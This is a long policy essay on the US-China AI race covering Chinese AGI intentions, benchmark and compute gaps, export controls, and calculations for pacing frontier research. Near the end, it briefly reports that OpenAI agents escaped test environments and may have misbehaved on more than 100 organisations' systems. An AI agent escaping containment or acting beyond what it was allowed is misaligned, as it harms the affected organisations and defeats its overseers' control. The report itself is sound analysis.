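An argument can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Scale AI's defence contracts aren't evidence about how good Chinese models are. After Aschenbrenner published his essays, he started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Both a cynic and a sincere believer would do this.

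A speaker's interests matter most when nobody else can check the claim. Readers can test a published benchmark without trusting the company that cites it. But they have to rely largely on trust when someone describes a secret Chinese project, or an unreleased model that supposedly proves how close the race is, so it is reasonable to discount such claims when they come from an interested party.

The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the research groups that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy on China. Hyams sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI regulation. The Global Times, the Chinese state newspaper that reported Johnson's remarks, quotes experts who dismiss the American debate about slowing down as a shared effort to contain China, a view that suits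 Beijing. Nearly everyone in this debate has a stake in it, but that alone doesn't prove them wrong.

### How a false story can become true

Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. America announces a race, spends more and restricts chip sales. China sees this as hostile and spends more too. American officials then point to the Chinese spending as proof that the race was real all along.

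There is some evidence for each step. Chan says that export controls pushed the whole Chinese chip industry to build its own supply chain. Edelman wonders whether Xi, who had long called for domestic chips, would have found enough support at home for such a costly effort without the controls, and adds that "we may never know". Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

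Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays from Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project. The contributors think the race story is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling. The project's director, Verity Harding, was DeepMind's first global head of policy.

This argument also limits the criticism. Once both governments act on the story, each has a real competitor, and pointing out that the story began as a fiction is no longer much use. It is also not clear that America started it alone. Edelman sees the race as mostly a justification for policy in America but thinks it is "more baked into the dynamic in China". Abiri also finds a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, because in 2023 Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI,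 though it kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

After DeepSeek released R1, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that Americans took the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 as proof that their country was falling behind. Many came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The United States went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles anyway, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had built more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

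## What Beijing and Chinese labs say they are competing for

Americans believed in the missile gap because they misjudged what the Soviet Union was building. Premise 1 of the race argument also depends on a judgement about a rival, in this case China. In its strongest form, the premise is that Beijing is racing to superintelligence and would continue whatever America did. Chinese officials have published a great deal about what they want from AI, and most of it concerns factories, public services and economic growth. But the heads of some Chinese labs talk about superintelligence much as their American rivals do.

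### From the 2017 plan to "AI Plus"

China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" in its 2017 plan. It wanted China to occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its targets for that year were a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time, and related industries worth more than 10 trillion. The Council listed defence among the uses of AI and wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results. It also hoped for breakthroughs in "brain-inspired" and "autonomous" intelligence, but most of its goals for 2030 concern industry, training centres and laws, and none requires a machine that can do all human mental work.

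China's State Council puts even more emphasis on use in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), better known as "AI Plus". The Council wants smart devices and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The intended uses range from crop breeding and industrial design to elder care and disaster warnings. Officials can meet such targets with models well behind the frontier, as long as the models are cheap and people use them.

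The State Council is still pursuing frontier AI, since AI Plus also supports new model designs, AI chips and very large computing clusters. The South China Morning Post noted that the policy does not call for pursuing AGI, but interpreted its attention to basic capabilities as a sign of wider ambitions.

AGI appeared in a national plan in March 2026, when China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, the main guide to policy until 2030. One clause calls on the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* complains that the subject gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages. A commenter replied that the Chinese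 phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, may be better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", meaning systems that can do many kinds of task but need not match people at all of them.

Whichever translation is right, the clause gives no date or number, while AI Plus gives both for adoption. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, much of the new plan's language on AI repeats AI Plus almost word for word, and the brief mention of AGI suggests that Beijing still cares more about near-term uses.

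### What Beijing proposes to other countries

In AI Plus, the State Council calls AI an "international public good" and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it. Premier Li Qiang had announced a global action plan on AI governance a month earlier. The Wire China (2025) reports that Chinese scientists and policy experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes in February 2025. They proposed international cooperation to prevent "substantial AI risks". The foreign ministry said in July 2026 that it would push for an early start to a new World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the state broadcaster CRI (2026).

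Xi Jinping spoke at a conference in Shanghai the same day. According to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he asked for open-source development, AI that always stays under human control, respect for different civilizations, and an important role for the UN. Much of this also suits China, whose labs make the most popular open-weight models. Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, Beijing's usual complaint about American chip controls.

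*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's account of Xi's White House meeting with Trump on September 24. Xi said that the two countries "may have competition, but they may cooperate even more", and that AI "must be kept under human control". Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. By China's account, Xi wanted somewhat more, including joint work to prevent misuse.

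Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, again with the aim of keeping people in control. But in his address to Asia-Pacific leaders that day, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he talked about growth, calling the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urging the "broad application" of AI.

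It is hard to tell how much Xi means by "human control". The translators of AI Plus point out that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). A Chinese official who asks for AI that is *anquan* and controllable may be worried about a model that escapes its operators, criminals who misuse it, or chatbots that criticize the Party. The State Council asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2017, long before any lab had agents that could escape. The phrase "always under human control" is closer to the fear Amodei describes.

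If Xi does share that fear, it matters a good deal for the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe, because their way out of a race depends on both governments seeing the danger. So far, though, Xi has only made statements, and he gave up nothing by making them.

### What the labs say they want

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), has gone further than any Chinese official. In September 2025 he called AGI "a certainty" and said that "the ultimate goal is ASI", or artificial superintelligence (quoted in Johnson 2025). He was speaking at the annual conference of Alibaba's cloud business, which sells computing power to people who build and run AI, so he had the same reason to promise superintelligence as the American executives whose predictions critics discount.

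Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. He said its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Justin Wong, an engineer at Moonshot, also brought up AGI in July 2025 while explaining why the company had released its model Kimi K2 with open weights.

Wong's first reason for open release was reputation, which a young company needs. Outside developers also improve the software around an open model for free. Because anyone can run the weights and check the results, the company can't use a clever product to hide a weak model. Wong thought this pressure made open release a better fit with the goal of AGI.

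Liang's reasons were similar, though he put more weight on talent. He argued that secrecy protects a lab only briefly, since even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. In his view, researchers enjoy seeing other people build on their work, so open release helps a lab recruit and keep them. Alibaba's motive is more openly commercial. Wu has compared the role he wants for Qwen to that of Android, the free operating system on most of the world's phones. Developers who build on Qwen may well rent Alibaba's computers to run it.

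The state has supported open source since the 2017 plan, and AI Plus encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. The labs also favour openness, but for their own reasons, and they might stop if those reasons went away.

Open release is also an odd policy for a lab that hopes to win a race outright, because it lets rivals, including American ones, run and study the lab's best model. A lab that expected superintelligence soon, and wanted the unrecoverable lead that Brose describes, would presumably keep its best work private. Alibaba did withhold the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of September 2025, but wanting to sell access to the model is enough to explain that.

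### The evidence for and against a Chinese race to superintelligence

Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, testified to Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve many industries and services, and that achieving AGI is not their goal (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). In his view, China is running several races at once: to make models that need less compute, to get people to use them, to put AI into robots and vehicles, and to make its own chips.

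The spending fits this account. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and Chan put the four biggest American spenders' plans for 2026 at $650 billion. China's government has a new $138 billion venture capital fund, with robotics as a key target. Even if it spent the whole fund on frontier models in one year, that would be about a fifth of what the four American companies planned to spend.

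ChinaTalk wrote a debate between an imaginary believer in a Chinese race to AGI and a sceptic. The post *Comprehensive up to date resources* quotes ChinaTalk's verdict, which mostly favours the sceptic. ChinaTalk found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon, and no central project to build it. The believer's best argument was that DeepSeek's success had led to high-level meetings and new investment. But ChinaTalk thought the excitement about DeepSeek was mostly producing applications, with companies adding it to everything from WeChat to air conditioners.

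Johnson disagrees in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, where he treats DeepSeek's R1 and Wu's remark as signs that the party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. The inference is weak because Wu speaks for a company. Chan knows that Wu and Liang talk about AGI but still finds policymakers focused on other things.

Johnson is more persuasive when he argues that Beijing doesn't have to choose between wide use and AGI. Some Chinese researchers think that AI will become general by dealing with the real world. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes projects in the city that expose AI to practical problems, which the think tank believes supports China's progress towards general AI. If the Wuhan researchers are right, a robot on an assembly line is partly an AGI experiment, and AI Plus's emphasis on use doesn't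 show that Beijing lacks interest in AGI. The race would still differ from the one Americans describe, because the pace of factory work would limit how fast the robots learn.

Chan attributes China's priorities partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. A lab without the chips or money for the biggest training runs will work on efficiency whether or not it is aiming for superintelligence. If policy is the main cause, China would behave much the same with more chips, but if the shortage is the main cause, selling China chips could start the race that sceptics say isn't happening. China's present behaviour fits both explanations, and nobody can tell which cause matters more while export controls are in place.

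Beijing's treatment of its own labs is better evidence of its aims. *China Bulletin* (2026), published by the USCC, the commission that recommended an AGI Manhattan Project for America, reports that Chinese leaders have pressed labs to use domestic hardware. Chan expects Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's, so a lab that switches to them will probably train its next model more slowly. If Beijing thought that superintelligence was two years away and that the first to build it would dominate the world, it would want its labs to use the best chips they could get. It seems willing to lose some time now to be independent later, which suggests that it expects a long contest.

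Chinese labs might still build dangerous systems without any order from Beijing. Chan notes that they are working on coding and on agents that can carry out long tasks. An AI needs both abilities to do AI research. If recursive self-improvement comes out of ordinary commercial work, as Amodei says it did in America, a Chinese lab could start it while officials were focused on the adoption of smart devices. The sceptics' evidence counts against a national race to superintelligence, but it doesn't rule out a lab starting self-improvement in this way.

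### Military AI

China's armed forces want AI too, and officials are quite open about this. Janes reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan prioritises the army's move to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defence and attack.

China's military is competing with the United States in AI, and American officials have good reason to worry about falling behind. But a drone that finds its own target, or software that plans supply routes, needs much less than superintelligence. It also has to run on hardware the army can make in large numbers, which favours efficient models and Chinese-made chips. China's military plans therefore support the case for keeping American forces up to date, but they are poor evidence that Beijing is trying to build a system that could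 defeat every other army.

### The race argument in reverse

Chinese officials make their own race argument, with America as the rival. They say that America will keep restricting China whatever China does, and that a country that buys its chips from a rival can lose its supply overnight. They conclude that China must quickly learn to make everything itself.

Much of the evidence for this comes from American policy. Chan told Congress that two rounds of controls, under the first Trump administration and then under Biden, "sent shockwaves" through the party-state and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese makers had about 41 percent. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) notes that the new five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to make China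 a leader in AI and other advanced technologies, and Chan says the phrase applies to chips in particular. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) presents self-reliance and domestic computing power as central to China's AI policy and describes the state as mobilizing resources nationwide.

Chan calls the chip programme "Manhattan Project-like". It is China's closest known equivalent to the crash programme that some Americans want for AGI, but its aim is a supply chain that nobody can cut off. Beijing could want that even if it thought superintelligence was impossible.

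China set out in 2014, before the US export controls, to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. The controls made the programme more urgent and easier to defend at home. Lifting them probably wouldn't end it, because Chinese planners now know that Washington is willing to cut them off and could do it again.

The Chinese argument has the same weakness as the American one, in that its first premise treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. The two arguments also reinforce each other. Chips that China makes to secure its factories' supply can train frontier models just as well, so American planners have to allow for that use whatever Beijing intended.

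### How much public statements can reveal

China can keep a strategic project quiet. American pressure had stopped it from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the most advanced chips, but a laboratory in Shenzhen built a prototype of one. The public learned of it from Reuters in December 2025. A small superintelligence project could be hidden in the same way, so the absence of one from published plans is weak evidence that none exists.

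A project that needs the whole country is much harder to hide, because provincial officials, state banks and universities have to know what Beijing wants from them. They usually learn this from public plans. A commenter on the five-year plan says its main priorities usually influence the criteria for promotion.

Published documents are good evidence against a Chinese Apollo programme for superintelligence, but weak evidence against a secret laboratory. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Beijing is running a small secret project, and that such a project would have an 80 percent chance of leaving no public trace. Finding no trace lowers the analyst's estimate only to about 17 percent. If the analyst also gives a national mobilization a 20 percent chance, but thinks it would have only a 10 percent chance of leaving no trace, finding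 none lowers that estimate to about 2 percent.

But a secret laboratory would still need compute, which China is short of. The clearest sign that Beijing had changed course would be if it took chips from several companies and gave them to one lab, because that would sacrifice the wide use of AI it now promotes. Employees and customers of the companies that lost their chips would notice. Very large data centres with no obvious customers would be a less certain sign, since satellite images can't show what a data centre is training.

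Changes in official language would be easier to spot, such as a date or a budget for AGI, or promotion criteria that reward model capability more than use. A halt in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* recommends using published science in a similar way, to supplement secret intelligence. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all stopped releasing weights and papers within a few months, US officials would have reason to ask why, although the explanation might be purely commercial.

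Xi's words about human control would also be more credible if Beijing made its labs report when a model begins to do a large part of their research, or held back a strong Chinese model because nobody could show that it was safe. Chinese regulators have delayed models before, as they did with Baidu's chatbot, but that was for a security review under rules that strictly control content. Holding back a politically harmless, commercially valuable model would be much more convincing, because China would lose something by doing so.

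## How large is the American lead, and what would slowing down cost?

Whatever Beijing intends, America could lose its lead by slowing down only if Chinese labs are close enough to overtake it. They are a few percent behind on test scores and some months behind in model capability, and they have a tenth to a fifth of the compute. People who measure the lead in months tend to think America has very little room to slow down, while those who focus on compute tend to think it has plenty.

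### The lead in months

Analysts can measure the American lead by counting the months between a Chinese model's release and the earlier release of the first American model that did as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

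In early 2026 the American lead seemed to be near its shortest. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, had been about four months behind the best closed ones. But in May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind.

Part of the difference comes from the tests, because the Center keeps the questions for some of them private. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* took the result to mean that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public benchmarks and that the model did worse on unfamiliar tasks. The commenter also offered a less charitable reading, that the US government had found American models best on tests only it can run. Private questions are the best protection against a model that has been trained on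 the test, but outsiders can't check whether the testers treated both models fairly.

Estimates from November are closer to the Center's. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the lead at six to nine months, the same range Sacks gave in June. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

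Comparing release dates leaves out models that labs use only internally. If an American lab tests a model for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab releases its own at once, the American lab's lead is three months longer than the gap between the release dates.

### Benchmark scores and Kimi K3

Test scores make the gap look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, found that the best Chinese models scored 9 percent below the best American ones in May 2026 and 6 percent below in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent below over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3 percent by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

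A 3 percent gap in test scores can reflect a lag of many months, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. If one model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 93, their scores differ by about 3 percent, but the second makes nearly twice as many mistakes. Eliminating those extra mistakes may take a lab half a year.

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted K3's wins on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, even though Moonshot chose the tests.

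People reacted more to the number of Chinese labs near the frontier than to any one score. A month earlier, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence said K3 showed that Zhipu's success "was not a one-off". Within a week of the release, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that American AI policy was at a crucial crossroads. Observers also argued about how K3 had got so close. The essay *America First* cites a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of how much K3 owed to American models and how much to Moonshot's own work, but says Leech probably wouldn't be very confident in the numbers. It still calls the Chinese teams extremely talented, because they are only months behind with far less compute.

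Analysts drew different conclusions from the same period. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), published two months before K3, had America ahead in frontier models. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study published the month after K3, judged the two sides to be at parity. They compared China with the G7 countries and their partners across everything that AI depends on:

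| Part of the industry | Who is ahead |
|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China, dominant |
| Energy | China |
| Semiconductors | G7 and partners, dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7 and partners, dominant |
| AI models | Parity |
| Networks | G7 and partners, slightly |
| Connected devices | China, dominant |
| Digital applications and services | G7 and partners, dominant |

### The lead in compute

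The United States has much more AI compute than China, though estimates of the ratio range from five to one to ten to one. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, or five to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives shares of 77 and 12 percent, or a little over six to one. Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven to one, Parrack at about nine to one, and the blogger Scott Alexander at ten to one, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

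The estimates cover different dates, and Wang writes that the gap keeps widening. They also count different things. An analyst can count the chips inside each country or the chips that its companies can use, including those they rent abroad or smuggle in. The figure can cover all of a country's chips or only those it adds in a year. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate.

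The gap between single sites can be even larger. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison is a better guide to the largest model each side could train in one place than to national totals. China has plenty of power for such sites. Wang writes that it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. But it is short of chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

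China is unlikely to make up the shortage soon. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware is catching up on many technical measures but that major bottlenecks still hold it back. CFR estimates that Huawei's output will fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027 because Nvidia's is growing faster. That estimate generously assumes that Huawei will make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

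China can be only seven months behind the US with a seventh or a tenth of the compute because, as RAND points out, even American companies use only a fraction of theirs to train frontier models. A country with 12 percent of the world's compute can still train a very good model, but it has less left over for running the model for millions of users, trying out many research ideas, or supporting several leading labs at once. Justin Lin, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, says in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that daily demand takes up "the vast majority of our compute" while OpenAI and others put theirs into next-generation research.

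Alexander estimates that ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years. Chinese labs trail by less than that, so something other than their own compute must be helping them keep up.

### What wears a lead away

Followers also get some help without copying a model. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls, so more developers can afford that level each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this an access effect. The same savings also give every developer more ability for its money, which they call a performance effect. Suppose costs halve every year. A model that takes $1 billion of compute to train today will take $125 million in three years, and a poorer lab can then build it. But the richer lab's $1 billion will then buy what would cost $8 billion today. Followers can therefore reach every level in turn while the leader stays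 ahead.

Distillation is even cheaper, and Wang credits it with keeping Chinese labs "not far behind" for a while. But it works only on models that outsiders can query, so Chinese labs can't use it on a model that an American lab keeps for internal use. American labs can also close accounts used for distillation, although the owners can open new ones.

A lab that steals a model's weights, its trained parameters, gets the whole model at once, even if the owner never released it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" because a state that stole weights or training secrets could erase much or all of it overnight. Parrack adds that frontier labs are not on course to keep out a determined state and would probably need government help to do so. A thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. If both countries had the same model and America had nine times the compute, America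 could run nine copies for each Chinese one.

Ideas spread more slowly through published research than through spying, and a new product can show others that a method works, as OpenAI's o1 did. Alexander thinks the US and China each soon learn or steal most of the other's advances. He finds no strong evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot gets more out of each chip than American labs do.

Chip smuggling and the rental of American compute to Chinese developers reduce the American lead in compute. When Alexander wrote, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that polices chip exports, had about $50 million a year for that work. The rules have since become stricter. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026) reports that a November rule closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American compute in foreign data centres. On November 23 the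 department also blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

Rhodium Group estimated how enforcing export controls would change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute that Chinese firms can use. If Washington enforces its controls on smuggling and rental and withdraws the licences for H200 chips, the American advantage in 2027 would double from 6:1 to 12:1. If Trump instead makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the advantage would peak at 7:1 in 2027 and fall to 5:1 or 3:1 by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes for itself.

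### What could widen it

Recursive self-improvement works in the other direction. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. All its contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

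A lag of a few months could then matter much more than it does now, as Brose argues. Automation also makes compute more valuable. A lab with more chips can already run more experiments, but it needs people to design them. Once AI does the research, more chips also mean more researchers. The American advantage in compute could therefore start to lengthen the lag, as well as letting the leader do more during it.

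Fist, Khan and colleagues are more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this will speed up AI progress. Rhodium Group likewise leaves open whether full automation would give the front-runner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. Theft would remain a danger in either case, and perhaps become a greater one, since a thief could use a stolen automated researcher for its own research.

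### Forethought's calculation

Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks America's lead is large enough for its labs to pace the frontier, because its advantage in compute is worth several years, although its models are only a few months ahead. By pacing the frontier, Parrack means that a lab uses less compute for research than it could but keeps selling and running AI as before.

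The calculation starts from single labs. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, a smaller advantage than the national nine to one. (It follows that the Chinese lab has a larger share of its own country's compute.) This doesn't make research 3.5 times as fast, because researchers need the results of some experiments before they can design the next ones. Parrack estimates that it makes research about 1.9 times as fast if both labs have equally capable models. That is close to what you get if speed rises with the square root of compute:

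√3.5 ≈ 1.9.

If an American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and both devote the same share to research, the American lab could keep pace with about 29 percent of its current research compute. It could use the other 71 percent for safety, security or serving customers. If it instead kept 57 percent on research, it would have twice the Chinese lab's research compute and work about 1.4 times as fast.

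The square root is the least certain part of this calculation. If extra compute helped less than Parrack thinks, 3.5 times as much might make research only 1.5 times as fast, and if it helped more, perhaps 2.4 times as fast. But the 29 percent doesn't depend on the square root, because two equally efficient labs with the same research compute would move at the same speed either way.

If American labs do research 1.9 times as fast, however, their lead should be growing. A Chinese lab relying on its own work would need about 13 months to make the seven months of progress that now separate it from the frontier, and would fall further behind in the meantime. Yet Epoch AI has estimated the lag at between four and fourteen months since 2023, and in early 2026 it seemed to be near the bottom of that range. Either Chinese labs get nearly half their progress from American work, through distillation,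 publications or theft, or the American advantage in research speed is smaller than Parrack thinks.

The first possibility strengthens the case for slowing down, because Chinese labs would have less to copy. In the second case, an American lab that cut its research to 29 percent might fall behind.

On the national figures, America has nine times as much compute as China. If China has 1 unit and puts half of it into research, it has 0.5 left for running AI. America can match that research with 0.5 of its 9 units and have 8.5 left, 17 times as much as China. If four American labs each separately matched all of China's research, America would have 7 left, or 14 times as much. Parrack treats this remaining compute as a workforce. America could put several AI defenders against every AI attacker that China fielded and still have more AI workers everywhere else. This assumes that the two sides'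 models are about equally good, and that companies and armies can find useful work for so many copies.

Parrack also thinks slowing down may not delay progress much. By late October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The company had also notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. A steadier pace could be as fast overall if it prevented such setbacks. But some of them came from agents escaping their test environments, and better containment might have prevented those without a slowdown.

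In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that a lab uses to make its models more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) by about a year. That delay is longer than almost every estimate of the lead in months, so by that measure the cap would break Amodei's rule of slowing down only as much as the lead allows.

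By Parrack's method, it looks as if an American lab could almost keep up with a Chinese one under the same cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, a lab uses 64 percent of its compute to make models more capable. Cutting that share to 15 percent would leave less than a quarter of the compute it had for this work, slightly below the 29 percent it needs to keep up. If a Chinese lab also used 64 percent, the American lab would progress about a tenth more slowly. But Lin says that serving customers takes up most of his lab's compute. If a Chinese lab could use only a third of its compute for research, the American lab would still progress about a quarter faster under the cap.

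### Three ways the calculation could fail

Parrack raises three objections: China might pool its compute when America can't, export controls might fail while America is going slowly, and America might lose its lead by accident.

Comparing single labs is no longer enough if Beijing puts all of China's chips into one project. If America has nine times as much compute as China, an American lab would need more than 11 percent of America's compute to have more than all of China. If America has five times as much, the lab would need more than 20 percent. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project expects America to keep its lead in compute even in a scenario where China pools almost all its compute by 2027 and America pools barely any.

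China has already started to connect its data centres through a national network, launched in 2022 to share computing power across the country, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. The target was more than 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). A network of distant sites is better suited to serving users than to training one huge model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. Pooling compute for such a run would also leave less for the customers Chinese labs can barely serve now, and for the wide use of AI that Beijing wants.

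The second objection is more serious. Under Rhodium Group's deal scenario, America's advantage in compute could be only three to one by 2030. If each lab's advantage shrank in proportion, from 3.5 to about 1.2, an American lab would need about 86 percent of its research compute to match a Chinese one, leaving little for anything else. By the same calculation as before, America would still have five times as much compute for running AI. So the case for pacing research, like Amodei's, depends heavily on export controls, while the advantage in running AI would remain even if the controls became much less effective.

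America might also lose its lead by misjudging how far ahead it was. A lab that had capped its research could raise the cap quickly, since it would still have the chips. Working 1.9 times as fast as its rival, it would make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. That would be soon enough in ordinary competition, but perhaps too late if the rival's AI had already started to improve itself recursively.

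That risk is smaller if a slowdown in America would slow China too, as Hyams and Graylin expect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues agree in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), and add that Chinese companies would have less advanced American models and methods to steal. Some conservatives are also open to slowing down but don't want to rely on this effect alone. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* says that a government thinking about pacing must make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

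### What safety rules would cost

Most AI safety laws require much less than pacing. Alexander looked at bills in California and New York and a proposal for a federal law. They mostly required the largest labs to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could.

He estimated the cost of testing from the annual budgets of two nonprofits that already do it, METR (about $5 million) and Apollo Research (about $15 million). Allowing for higher salaries, he assumed OpenAI would spend $25 million. He expected its next large model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent to the cost. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent. He allowed perhaps another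 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With about 2 percent added in total, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

Alexander estimates that ten times the compute is worth one to two years. At that rate, a 2 percent increase in cost would mean losing three to six days. He grants that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and a 20 percent increase would mean losing one to two months, a good part of a six-month lead.

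Alexander's estimate treats every burden as an expense, and a rich lab can pay most expenses. However, the compulsory waiting period that Amodei proposes would delay a lab no matter how much it spent. The estimate is therefore useful against the claim that requiring disclosure and testing will lose the race, but it is little help in judging a speed limit or a cap on research.

Alexander compares how much of its lead America would lose through safety rules with how much it would lose by selling chips to China. The Institute for Progress calculated that one proposal to sell advanced Nvidia chips to China would cut America's advantage in new compute from between ten and thirty times to about two times. On these figures, someone who opposes safety rules for fear of China but supports those sales, as Alexander says Sacks does, is worrying about the much smaller loss.

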